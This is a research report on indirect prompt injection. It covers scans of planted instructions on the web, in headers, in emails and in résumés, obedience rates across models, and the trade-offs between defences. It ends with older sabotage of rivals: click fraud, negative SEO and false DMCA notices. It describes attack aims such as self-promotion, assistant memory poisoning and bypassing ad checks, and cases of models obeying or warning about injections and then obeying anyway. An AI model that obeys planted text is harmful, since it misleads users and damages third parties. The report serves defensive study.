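The researchers sorted the injections by apparent aim. Many injections had more than one aim, so the figures below add up to more than the total. The researchers did not record victims, so those in the last column are inferred from each aim.

| Aim of the planted text | Injections | Websites | Likely loser if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 | Operator and user |
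| Restrict use of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 | Operator, often a company collecting data |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 | The bot's user |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Unclear |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Competitors |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | Operator or user |

Many of the people who wrote these injections were defending their own websites against automated data collection, which some readers would hesitate to call an attack. The conflict is between a site and the bots that visit it, and third parties mostly aren't involved.

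Google found a similar mixture in a scan it published in April 2026. Its security researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known injection phrases, used the Gemini model to classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. They found many pranks, including an instruction for assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Other websites contained instructions for assistants to stay away, to add useful context to a summary or to call the site's owner the best in the business.

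Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no totals, so the number of additional cases is unknown. The malicious cases it describes were attempts to steal data or delete files, which would harm users. Google classed self-promotion separately, so the increase is not evidence that more people are planting text at their competitors' expense.

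Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's scan and another by the security firm Forcepoint. It described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Injections are still rare, however, at one per 100,000 addresses.

Later scans have looked at narrower channels. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the technical information that servers send with each page, using 217 million responses from September 2026. Of the 7,959 sites whose headers included something written for AI systems, nearly all just pointed to another resource. Thirty attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps, the security company that published the scan, also checked llms.txt files, in which website owners provide information for AI systems, and found injections in those of two out of 113,457 sites.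 Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covered 584,107 such files and found injections in only a few. Normally only a site's operator can write in headers or llms.txt files, so these scans can't show what reviewers or commenters plant on other people's pages.

Most of the individual cases that security companies have published would also make users lose money or data. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes 12 cases in March 2026. Four were attempts to make an agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000. The fake licence fee that Zscaler found was another such attempt.

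Unit 42 considers the technique "actively weaponized", but it ranks cases by what the attacker is trying to do, not by whether the attack works. A one-line instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical, even if an agent is unlikely to follow it. The most common aims in its data were producing irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 gives no total number of cases, so these shares can't be turned into a rate.

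At least one large company has planted prompts too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts to request local data and operating instructions from visiting agents, which exposed the agents' users. The company used the prompts to counter abuse and says it will stop.

### Businesses that promote themselves

About a tenth of the injections in the large study (1,521 of 15,387) were attempts to influence somebody's reputation. Even if all of them had come from Common Crawl, that would be only 1.3 per million addresses.

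The researchers divide these prompts into five overlapping kinds. The largest group promotes content or a product (1,040 injections). The others are attempts to get a citation as a source (542), positive reviews (502), links to a website in the output (346) or a recommendation for a job candidate (48). All five kinds favour somebody. Competitors may still lose, but the people who wrote the prompts had no need to single anyone out.

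In February 2026, Microsoft found a more lasting form of self-promotion, which targets AI assistants' memory. Many assistants now store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that targeted this memory. Most asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or leading source, and the most aggressive added whole passages of marketing copy. The companies had attached the prompts to links and buttons that offered readers an AI summary.

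All 31 companies were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such links help explain why companies in so many industries used the same technique.

A prompt stored in memory could do competitors more damage than one on a web page, because it might affect every later question on the subject. A user who clicked a link in March might get a biased recommendation in June, with nothing in the June conversation to explain it. Microsoft says that the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed, so 50 prompts could be a large or tiny share of the total.

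Microsoft lists "competitor sabotage" as one of the dangers. In its invented scenario, a freelancer asks which invoicing tools other freelancers use, and the assistant keeps recommending one service because of a planted prompt. Rival services lose a customer, but the prompt only promotes its author's own product. The prompts that Microsoft quotes from real companies are all self-promotion too.

### The nearest cases to an attack on somebody else

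Two templates in the large study do more than praise their authors. One claims that its page is the authoritative source on a subject and tells AI systems to trust no other. It appeared 541 times, on 540 pages of a single website. If a model followed this instruction, anyone else who writes about those subjects would be at a disadvantage. Like the footnote that Nestaas and colleagues put on their own laboratory's page, the text discredits all other sources rather than a particular rival.

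The other template tells the AI system to send the user to a different website. It appeared 1,262 times, on 359 pages, again all on one site. Whether anybody would be harmed depends on who owns the two websites. A company that has moved to a new address could use such a prompt to redirect its own visitors, but if an outsider planted it, the site's owner would lose those visitors. Since operators wrote four fifths of the injections in the archive, the harmless explanation is more likely, though not certain.

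The figures also depend heavily on a few sites. The first template accounts for nearly all the demands to be cited, and so for more than a third of all the reputation prompts. Copies of the two templates together outnumber the reputation prompts, so the researchers can't have counted every copy of the second as one. Including all the redirections, which come from one website, would raise the category's share from about 10 per cent to as much as 18 per cent.

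Three of Unit 42's cases also involve losses to outsiders. In December 2025 it reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated comments. The page contained text telling any AI system that reviewed adverts to approve it. An advertising platform would operate such a system, so a shopper who bought the glasses would be a third party. The scammer, though, wanted money from any shopper rather than a particular one. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack getting past an ad-checking system in actual use.

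Another site claimed to be the official Indian site of a well-known betting brand and the only source to trust. If an assistant relied on these claims, it could send users to a phishing site and the real brand could lose customers, as DeBank could have to the copy that Zscaler found. The victim here is a particular company, but the impostor relies on its good reputation and so isn't trying to destroy it.

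The third case is the closest to disparagement. A Costa Rican spa's website contained text instructing AI systems to write only praise and leave out anything negative. Unit 42 says the text was also meant to produce invented comparisons in the spa's favour. Such comparisons would make competitors look worse, so other local spas might have lost bookings even if the text contained no accusations against them.

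### What the scans cannot see

Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login or disallow crawling. Google acknowledges that people have observed prompt injections on social media and says it has left them for a separate study. Private messages, emails and documents are also missing. None of these scans would have found the hidden text in Matthew Elliott's court filings, which *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) compares to an old search-engine trick.

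Hidden instructions may be much more common in documents used to make decisions than on the public web as a whole. In the hireEZ collection, about one résumé in 1,400 contained them, roughly 70 times the rate of injections per address on Common Crawl. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a higher rate in résumés is unsurprising because their readers will make a decision about the author, which is not true of most web pages. Microsoft also found its 50 prompts by looking at links in email, not by crawling the web. The public web as a whole may therefore be one of the less likely places to find planted text that harms a competitor.

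Websites can also show different content to different visitors, and a crawler sees only the version sent to it. Andrews found 139 sites whose responses recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot. This shows that some sites already tell bots and people apart, though recording the difference is not an attack. The large study also misses text inside images, most languages other than English, and any wording that its list of phrases doesn't cover.

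That list also made subtler injections unlikely to appear in the results, because it consists largely of phrases people use to replace a model's current task outright. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that subtle persuasion is rare, which they base on finding that 99 per cent of the injections try to replace the task. The planted kettle review contained a request for a false description of the Birch but no instruction to abandon the task, so the scan might well have missed it.

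Nor can these methods find false claims that contain no instructions, such as the profiles of the invented marketer Fred Brazeal.

### How far absence is evidence of absence

The large study provides some evidence that crude sabotage is rare on the open web. Its researchers separately listed kinds of injection with as few as four examples, so they would probably have listed disparagement too if they had recognised more than a handful of cases. A few could still be among the 2,632 injections whose purpose they couldn't determine.

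The 139 websites are a better unit of analysis than the 1,521 reputation prompts, because one website supplied more than a third of the prompts. If the websites were a random sample and none of them attacked a rival, the true share of websites that do so could still be as high as about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even so, it would be surprising if attacks on rivals were as common as self-promotion among injections of this obvious kind.

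Most of the evidence also comes from a time when few people had much to gain from injections. The large study's pages date from October 2025. Of those that researchers could also find in an archive from a year earlier, about two thirds already had an injection. Many of the injections were therefore written for the simpler scrapers and chatbots of 2024 rather than for agents that shop. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. This forecast is a reason not to assume that the low rates of 2025 will last.

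The scans provide almost no evidence about sabotage in private documents, and none about false accusations written for AI systems to repeat. They would have missed such accusations no matter how many there were. Finding them requires checking whether damaging statements about businesses are true and who wrote them, which is much harder than searching for a phrase.

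## How often models obey planted text, and what defences leave open

Planted text harms people only if a model acts on it. How often models do so depends on who wrote the text, how many attempts they had and what they wanted the model to do, so published rates vary widely.

### Prompts taken from real websites

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, researchers selected 100 differently worded injections from those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 results by hand.

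Models followed the planted text in 3.9 per cent of the plain-text trials, compared with 1.1 per cent for both HTML and snapshots and 0.2 per cent for full responses. The researchers say the plain-text rate was higher because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Small models did worst, at 8.0 per cent on plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for the other groups.

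Part of the improvement on the longer formats is misleading, because a model that produces nothing can't obey an injection. Models failed to produce a usable summary in 20.3 per cent of the HTML trials and 25.8 per cent of the full-response trials, mainly because the pages were too long for them. The snapshots are better evidence that page structure helps, because models failed on only 3.5 per cent of them.

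Closed commercial models pointed out the injection in 25.1 per cent of trials, and small models did so in 4.8 per cent. But in six trials, a model warned about the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

Nearly all the injections in the full collection are instructions to abandon the task, and often to produce nonsense instead. The trials are therefore weak evidence about how a model would respond to a request to make one kettle look worse than another.

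### Attackers who can keep trying

The people who wrote those prompts mostly didn't know which systems would read them. By contrast, contestants in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran could see the agent's conversation so far, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could revise their text after each failure. They were competing for $40,000 in prizes.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other 11 models in between. These rates look similar to those for the website prompts, which counted as successful if the model followed them at all. The contestants had the harder task of making the agent take one particular action, usually without any sign of it in the final response. The competition rates also count every failed draft as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper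 bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers seldom know so much about the agent.

A persistent attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. If those attempts had been independent, at least one would almost always have succeeded by then, so some of the test cases must have resisted every attempt. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

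TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 figures for indirect attacks, which succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. These rates are averages across OpenAI's own test environments, so they don't measure how likely a real product is to fail. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a month later, so the rates no longer cover its newest models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, which hosted the competition.

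The pipeline determines whether the single-attempt or repeated-attempt rate is the better guide. The single-attempt rate suits résumé screening, because a job applicant usually submits one résumé and learns little from a rejection. The repeated-attempt rate is more relevant to product-review summaries, where a reviewer can see whether the public summary changed.

### What the main defences do

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the operator and user over anything in outside material, as OpenAI does. They can also add a detector (a program or second model) that looks for suspicious text and removes it before the main model reads it. Both methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that an attack will fail.

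Action limits can give a guarantee, though a narrower one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to a two-step plan of reading the calendar and then emailing her boss. Planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third step. Piet and colleagues similarly recommend that web-browsing agents write a complete program for the task before seeing any web content.

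Operators often combine several defences, which can stop the agent from doing its job. In *Defense Composer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences alone and in combination. With no defences, the agent completed 80 per cent of normal tasks, and 13.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. One set of four defences stopped every attack in the standard test, but the agent then completed only 5 per cent of normal tasks. With a pair of other defences, 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5 per cent of normal tasks. When the researchers designed attacks for each combination, 8.0 per cent succeeded against the set of four, the same rate as against the pair.

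Most of the failures with the set of four defences occurred because one defence changed or removed text that another needed. Fixing those conflicts raised task completion from 5 to 35 per cent, still less than half the rate without defences.

### Why action limits do not protect judgements

An operator can list actions such as payments and emails in advance and forbid the ones a task doesn't need. But a score, ranking or summary is what the operator built the system to produce, so a rule about permitted actions wouldn't block a sentence that calls the Birch slow to boil.

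The product recommender that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe supports this argument. It has no dangerous actions for a designer to remove, yet the researchers still list the discrediting of other products as a threat. They also acknowledge that planted text in the calendar example could change the content of the email to the boss, even though the plan fixes its recipient.

Piet and colleagues examined 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, and judged that a fixed program could do 81 per cent of them without a model interpreting the pages. Action limits work well for these tasks. If a program sorts kettles by price, no model reads the instructions planted in a review. The other 19 per cent need a model's judgement, for example to find dissatisfied customers or choose the best software project, so planted text could still influence the result.

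The 81 per cent is an upper limit because it was calculated as if every website offered a complete and trustworthy interface for programs. The existing interface of one forum in the benchmark supports only 33 per cent of the forum's tasks.

One of the tasks that needs judgement is deleting negative reviews. The program can delete only reviews that the model has classed as negative, but planted text might affect that classification. Piet and colleagues call this kind of damage bounded, since the attacker can't make the agent do anything outside the program. This limit benefits the agent's user, but it does less for a customer whose honest review is deleted, because the program permits the very action that harms them.

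Action limits can protect outsiders by stopping an agent from emailing accusations to a company's customers or sending traffic to an unrelated website, because the user's task requires neither action. They don't help when the harmful output is of a kind that the task requires.

### Wrong amounts in permitted payments

The refund dispute from Zhang and colleagues shows that the problem extends beyond opinions. An agent resolving the dispute has to issue a refund, so a rule that allows refunds will also allow an inflated one. The researchers tested seven defences on their 90 tasks with five fairly old models. The table shows averages for three of the defences.

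| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Detecting and removing suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Limiting tool calls with a policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Tracking where each value came from (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The detector offered the best balance, wrongly removing legitimate material in only 1.1 to 4.8 per cent of the runs the researchers examined closely. With the detector in place, attacks that planted a goal succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.1 per cent for attacks that planted falsehoods.

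Russinovich (2026) found a similar weakness in *CounterSteer*, in a defence that alters the model's internal activity while it reads outside material. The defence largely prevented planted text from making the agent take a different action. But when the attack only tried to change a value in an action the agent was supposed to take, the defence stopped 13 of 18 attempts.

CaMeL's low attack rate shows that strict enough limits can protect a value such as an amount or a recipient. CaMeL lets an agent use such a value only if it comes from a trusted field, though in this test that restriction also blocked most ordinary work. The marketplace's order record establishes the correct refund amount, but no such record exists for how customers feel about the Birch or which applicant is best. A summary of customers' opinions has to come from the customers themselves, and the attacker has posted as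 one of them.

### Errors that resemble a normal answer

Many tests of prompt injection use demands that have nothing to do with the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such demands with requests for a plausible but wrong answer. In one example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and an attacker plants a request for one that gives the time as 11. The announcement would look normal to anyone who didn't know the correct time.

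The researchers gave each model three different injections per task and counted the task as a failure if any of them worked. These are the results for ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents:

| Model | Unrelated demand | Plausible but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
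| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

Meta-SecAlign-70B's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. It rejected nearly all the unrelated demands but gave a wrong answer on more than a third of the tasks. A low rate of obedience to unrelated demands is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a small change to a comparison or summary. On one set of summarising tasks, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 1.0 to 46.5 per cent.

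The test probably overstates the risk in some ways. The model that wrote the injections had seen a correct answer to each task, which an attacker might not have. The researchers also ran the tested models with little or no reasoning and no added defences. Three experts checked a sample of the supposedly wrong answers and found that about 9 per cent were not wrong.

Gong and colleagues did not test whether a model would disparage a chosen competitor. But a summary with one false detail resembles the kettle example much more than a page of nonsense does, so these rates are probably a better guide to that risk than the rates for unrelated demands.

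### Limiting what one source can change

For a product recommender, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose having the model read each review separately and report only on fixed categories, such as whether the product is easy to use. Ordinary software then combines the reports, so a review of one product can't affect the description of another.

The attacker could still post a review of the Birch itself, so the researchers add that no single review should have an unduly large effect. Suppose the model turns each review into a rating from 1 to 5 and the site shows the average. With 40 reviews, one planted review can change the average by at most 0.1 points, no more than an ordinary hostile review could. With five reviews, it can change the average by 0.8 points, so new and little-known products get less protection. The limit also does little against somebody who can post many reviews under different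 names.

This design makes the summary less useful. Somebody has to choose the categories in advance, and a shopper who knows little about kettles may leave out an important one. If no category covers a reviewer's warning that steam from the spout burns the user's hand, the summary omits the warning. The site also has to run the model 120 times for the three kettles instead of once, although it can store the results and reuse them.

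Job applicants get less protection, because a rival can still raise their score with planted text. Even if the model only extracts fixed facts from each résumé and ordinary software ranks the candidates, the text can make the model overstate the rival's years of experience.

### Checking and disputing decisions

A person who reads the original documents may notice what a model missed, as the judge in Matthew Elliott's case did, but it is hard to decide which documents to read. In the earlier example, the employer's software picks 10 of 200 applicants. Reading those 10 résumés takes little time and might expose an applicant who was selected because of a hidden boast. It would not reveal a strong candidate whom planted text had pushed down the ranking, because that person's résumé is among the 190 rejected.

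Reading all 190 would use up much of the time the software was meant to save. A random sample of 19 would be manageable but would have only a one-in-ten chance of including a particular victim. The employer could improve those odds by drawing the sample from rejected candidates who appear well qualified on a simple checklist.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded human reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary of a candidate is likely to repeat the model's mistake, so the review has to include the original résumé.

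If people can dispute a decision, the operator can focus its checks on cases where somebody suspects an error. The operator could remove the questionable text, run the system again and compare the results. If the system judged each item separately and stored the scores, the operator only has to leave out the questionable item's score and recalculate. In hiring, a rejected candidate couldn't run this check alone, because the employer can't hand over the other applicants' résumés.

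With a dispute process, a seller could challenge every honest complaint about its products, so the operator would also need somebody to judge the challenges. The process also does little for rejected candidates, who seldom have a reason to suspect planted text. They depend on the employer to check some rejections even when nobody has complained.

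## Sabotage in online advertising and search

There are few confirmed cases of planted text harming a chosen rival, but businesses were using automated systems to harm one another long before language models. Software determines which adverts appear, which websites rank highly and, to a large extent, which pages are removed after a copyright complaint. Court records and news reports describe several ways people have exploited that software to hurt a competitor, or threatened to.

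### Clicks on a rival's adverts

Search engines such as Google sell advertising space by auction. Advertisers bid to appear beside the results of a particular search, then pay each time somebody clicks on their advert. A competitor who clicks with no intention of buying costs the advertiser money. Enough of these clicks can use up the advertiser's budget, so its adverts stop appearing and the competitor can win the space.

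The best-documented case of this competitor click fraud involved two marketing firms, WickFire and TriMax Media. Both placed adverts for online shops, paid the search engine for the clicks and earned a commission when a customer bought something. WickFire sued TriMax in 2014, and the case went to trial in early 2017. According to Goldman's *Catching Up On Some Recent Click Fraud Rulings*, jurors heard that the defendants had clicked on WickFire's adverts for 12 to 14 hours a day for months. The clicks totalled 4,080, and the jury heard that they could have put WickFire out of business. Over two months, that would be five or six clicks an hour, and fewer over a longer period.

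WickFire also accused TriMax of placing adverts that looked like WickFire's. The adverts carried WickFire's tracking number or referred to its coupon website, and they broke the rules of the shops and advertising networks that WickFire worked with. The jury found that TriMax had misrepresented WickFire as the source of the adverts, and awarded WickFire $2,318,000 for interference with its business relationships. Even at $10 a click, 4,080 clicks would cost only about $41,000, so most of the award was presumably for lost business rather than wasted clicks.

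TriMax alleged in return that WickFire had committed click fraud, manipulated Google's auctions and disparaged TriMax throughout the industry, according to the Western District of Texas' *WickFire, LLC v. TriMax Media, LLC, et al* (2017). Goldman adds that TriMax accused WickFire of using tracking codes similar to TriMax's to make TriMax look responsible for the manipulation. Each firm therefore claimed that the other had framed it, though TriMax's counterclaims failed.

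In 2021 an appeals court overturned the whole award. In *WickFire, L.L.C. v. Woodruff*, Owen (2021) explains that WickFire had "unquestionably" proved that TriMax meant to influence its business relationships, but Texas law also required proof of a broken contract, which WickFire hadn't shown. The imitation adverts may have made it look as if WickFire had broken its contracts, but it hadn't, and the shops were not obliged to keep using WickFire. WickFire's expert also estimated that a six-month delay to the coupon website cost $334,000, but he didn't show how he had calculated this. The judges did not reject the evidence about the clicking, and Owen stressed that they were not endorsing TriMax's conduct.

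Satmodo, a seller of satellite phones, accused a competitor, Whenever Communications, of using automated clicks to drain Satmodo's advertising budget and disguising where the clicks came from. In April 2017 a California judge accepted that such conduct, if it had occurred, would be unfair competition. However, the judge found that Satmodo's complaint did not support its claims under computer-crime law, and that Satmodo had not identified any specific customers it had lost.

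Satmodo then needed evidence that only its competitor, Whenever, had. In July 2018 the court ordered Whenever to list its devices, produce relevant browsing records and allow an inspection at its premises, according to Zapproved, which makes software for managing legal evidence. The case was dismissed. CHEQ, which sells protection against click fraud, reports that a judge found Whenever had not committed click fraud. A sudden rise in clicks is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, even when a company has an obvious rival to suspect.

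Most advertising fraud is committed for profit rather than to harm rivals. Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* describes a criminal scheme called 3ve, which infected about 1.7 million computers at its peak. The criminals used them to send fake visitors to more than 5,000 counterfeit websites and collected the advertising money. They did not care which advertisers lost money. Facebook's case against LionMobi and JediMobi also concerned fake clicks made for profit. Both companies agreed in 2021 to pay damages and accept a permanent ban, according to a later update to Romero's *Enforcing Against Click Injection Fraud* (2019).

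Estimates of the total cost of advertising fraud mostly count schemes like these, and many come from companies that sell protection. We can't learn much from them about how often one competitor attacks another. Goldman noted in 2017 that lawsuits over click fraud of any kind had become uncommon, which could mean that competitors rarely commit it or that victims rarely expect to prove it.

### A threat to get publishers suspended

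Fake clicks can also harm the website that displays an advert. Through its AdSense programme, Google places adverts on other people's websites and pays the owners, whom it calls publishers. A dishonest publisher can earn more by clicking the adverts on its own site, so Google's software looks for suspicious traffic and can suspend the publisher's account.

In February 2020, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2020), that the owner of several websites had received an email demanding $5,000 in bitcoin. If he didn't pay, the senders threatened to flood his sites with fake traffic until Google concluded that he was cheating and cut off his advertising income.

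Nobody has publicly identified the senders. In an interview with TechNewsWorld, Cassidy guessed that they had once sold fake clicks to dishonest publishers and were now using the same tools against honest ones to make them "look like the bad guys".

It's also unclear from Krebs's report whether they carried out the threat. The owner thought it was probably empty, although his account showed a substantial rise in invalid traffic over the previous month. Google had recently announced improvements to its detection of such traffic, which might explain the rise. The advertising technology company cool.co had seen no report of a publisher losing an account after receiving such an email.

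Google told Krebs that this kind of sabotage is "extremely rare in practice" and that its enforcement systems account for it. Google has far more data than anyone else, but it might miss the attacks that succeed. If someone framed a publisher well enough to fool the software, Google's records would show a cheating publisher and a justified suspension. As cool.co points out, saboteurs and ordinary fraudsters probably use the same methods.

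The senders could make money without attacking anyone, because an email costs almost nothing and a publisher might pay $5,000 to protect its main source of income. Several commenters on Krebs's article complained that they could hardly ever reach a person at Google about AdSense. Google has a form for publishers who believe they are victims of sabotage, but publishers who expect nobody to read it have more reason to pay.

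### Spam links pointed at a competitor

Search engines treat a link from one website to another as a sign that the second is worth visiting. Some marketers exploited this by building networks of worthless websites that linked to their clients. In 2012 Google introduced an algorithm called Penguin to lower the ranking of websites that benefited from such links. But anyone can link to any website, so a business could create spam links to a competitor, hoping that Google would lower the competitor's ranking. Marketers call this negative SEO (search engine optimization).

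Offers to lower competitors' search rankings predate Google's Penguin update. Search Engine Roundtable's *Companies Offer to Damage Your Competitors Search Engine Rankings*, which appears to date from 2006 or 2007, describes a marketing email that offered this service and threatened to spam the forums of people who didn't pay.

Google has changed its position several times on whether competitors can harm a website's ranking. It used to assure website owners on its help page that there was "almost nothing a competitor can do" to harm their ranking. By March 2012 it had replaced this with a statement that it "works hard to prevent" such harm, according to *Google's New Stance On Negative SEO* (Schwartz, 2012). Schwartz points out that the new wording came before Penguin, so it is not evidence that Penguin had made attacks easier. In 2007 Matt Cutts of Google had called attacks possible but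 very hard. In 2013 he said they had become easier but were still very rare, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013).

The most important change came in September 2016, when Google announced in *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi của chúng tôi* (Illyes, 2016) that Penguin would now devalue spam "rather than affecting ranking of the whole site". If Google ignores spam links, a cheat cannot use them to raise their own site's ranking or lower a victim's.

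In October 2021 John Mueller, an analyst at Google, described an exception to that protection. Mueller said that Google's systems try to ignore spam links, but that a very strong pattern of them can make its algorithms lose trust in the whole website. Rappler notes that Mueller had dismissed negative SEO as a meme only seven months earlier. According to PPC Land (2026), someone who ran a fertility clinic's website found links to it in spam comments on a blog, and Mueller reassured them in January 2026 that such links have no effect, "positive nor negative". That answer covers only links in comments, not other kinds of spam links.

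Some people who work in search marketing disagree with Google. In a June 2014 headline, Search Engine Roundtable reported a website owner's claim to have tested negative SEO and found that it works, though that test came before Google changed Penguin. Rappler describes a 2021 case in which a marketer it calls Stacy investigated a sudden fall in search traffic to a local retailer. Stacy found a huge jump in spam links and blamed a competitor's marketing agency, but never found proof. Stacy thought the competitor might not have known, because the agency could have included the attack in its service without explaining it.

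Stacy also could not be sure that the links caused the fall. Google often changes how it ranks websites, and some owners reported losing 70 to 85 per cent of their traffic after an update in December 2025. An owner looking for an explanation may find spam links that were there long before the drop. Google and the agencies also have a stake in the question, since Google wants website owners to trust its rankings and agencies can sell help against attacks. A convincing test would have to compare similar websites with and without the links. On the available evidence, negative SEO probably worked sometimes before 2016 and rarely works now.

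Mueller advises victims to ignore the links. In Search Engine Journal's *Google's John Mueller On How To Handle Negative SEO Attacks*, he argues that a competent competitor would not build links for someone else, and that an incompetent one's links would have no effect. The argument depends on links never doing harm, and it omits the loss of trust he described in 2021. Search Engine Roundtable reports that extortionists have emailed website owners, threatening them with spam links. As with the AdSense threat, extortionists can profit from the fear of an attack whether or not the attack would work.

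### False copyright notices

The clearest evidence of large-scale sabotage comes from copyright complaints. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a search engine can avoid liability for other people's infringements if it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice, so it has a strong reason to comply. The sender must swear, under penalty of perjury, to be acting for the copyright owner. Google (2023) says it receives requests to remove more than 600 million web addresses a year and often has to rely on the senders' honesty.

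Google gave that figure in a lawsuit it filed in California in November 2023 against two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. It accused them of using at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, particularly those of T-shirt sellers. The men appeared to be connected with T-shirt websites themselves, so their motive was apparently to remove competitors from search results. Google suspected that they had also sent false notices against another half a million addresses.

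Many of the notices were crude. The senders falsely claimed to represent Amazon, several sports teams and celebrities. One notice, supposedly on behalf of Elon Musk, complained about a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician". In some notices the company name was "TESTTT". Google reviews notices with a mixture of software and people, but it still removed many of the targeted pages. In its complaint, Google writes in one passage that it removed "a significant number" of them and implies in another that it removed all 117,000.

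The worst-hit business was a large advertiser that spent tens of millions of dollars a year on Google's search adverts. Between August and December 2022, the men targeted more than 35,000 of its web addresses. Google says the business and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue before Google restored the pages, much of it presumably during the holiday season. Google lost between $2 million and $3 million.

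Google traced the accounts to the two men in its own investigation. It believes that an account associated with Nguyen had advertised the method in a public video.

Neither man responded to the lawsuit, so the court ruled for Google by default in September 2024 (Davila, 2024, *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*). The order permanently bars the men from sending Google false notices, opening Google accounts, or using Google's products to harm anyone else. The figures are Google's own and were not challenged in court.

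Google originally sued for damages but asked for no money when it applied for the default judgment. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* doubts that the ruling will do much to deter others. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) argues more broadly that the law against false notices "has no real teeth".

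The T-shirt sellers were third parties to a dispute between Google and the people who sent it notices. The sellers lost sales, but Google had the account records that identified the culprits, and it had a reason to sue because it had lost advertising revenue and staff time. A victim would be less likely to get such help if the platform had lost nothing itself.

### When enforcement punishes the victim

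The false notices were a form of false-flag sabotage that made honest sellers look like copyright infringers, so Google removed them. The AdSense extortionists threatened to make a publisher look like a fraudster, and spam links can make a website look as if it has cheated to raise its search ranking. TriMax's imitation adverts could have led shops and advertising networks to drop WickFire for appearing to break their rules. Dishonest sellers have also framed one another on online marketplaces.

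Ordinary click fraud harms victims by making the search engine charge them for fake clicks, not by making them look guilty of anything. Stricter enforcement against fake clicks protects these victims, but it could make things worse for a publisher someone is trying to frame.

Platforms are vulnerable to false flags partly because they tend to assume that whoever benefits from cheating is responsible for it. This is usually reasonable, since most people who create spam links want to promote the website they link to, and most fake clicks on a publisher's adverts earn somebody money. A saboteur exploits the assumption by giving the victim a benefit that looks dishonest. A saboteur who sends a false copyright notice doesn't need to do this, because the law encourages platforms to act on an accusation before anyone has tested it.

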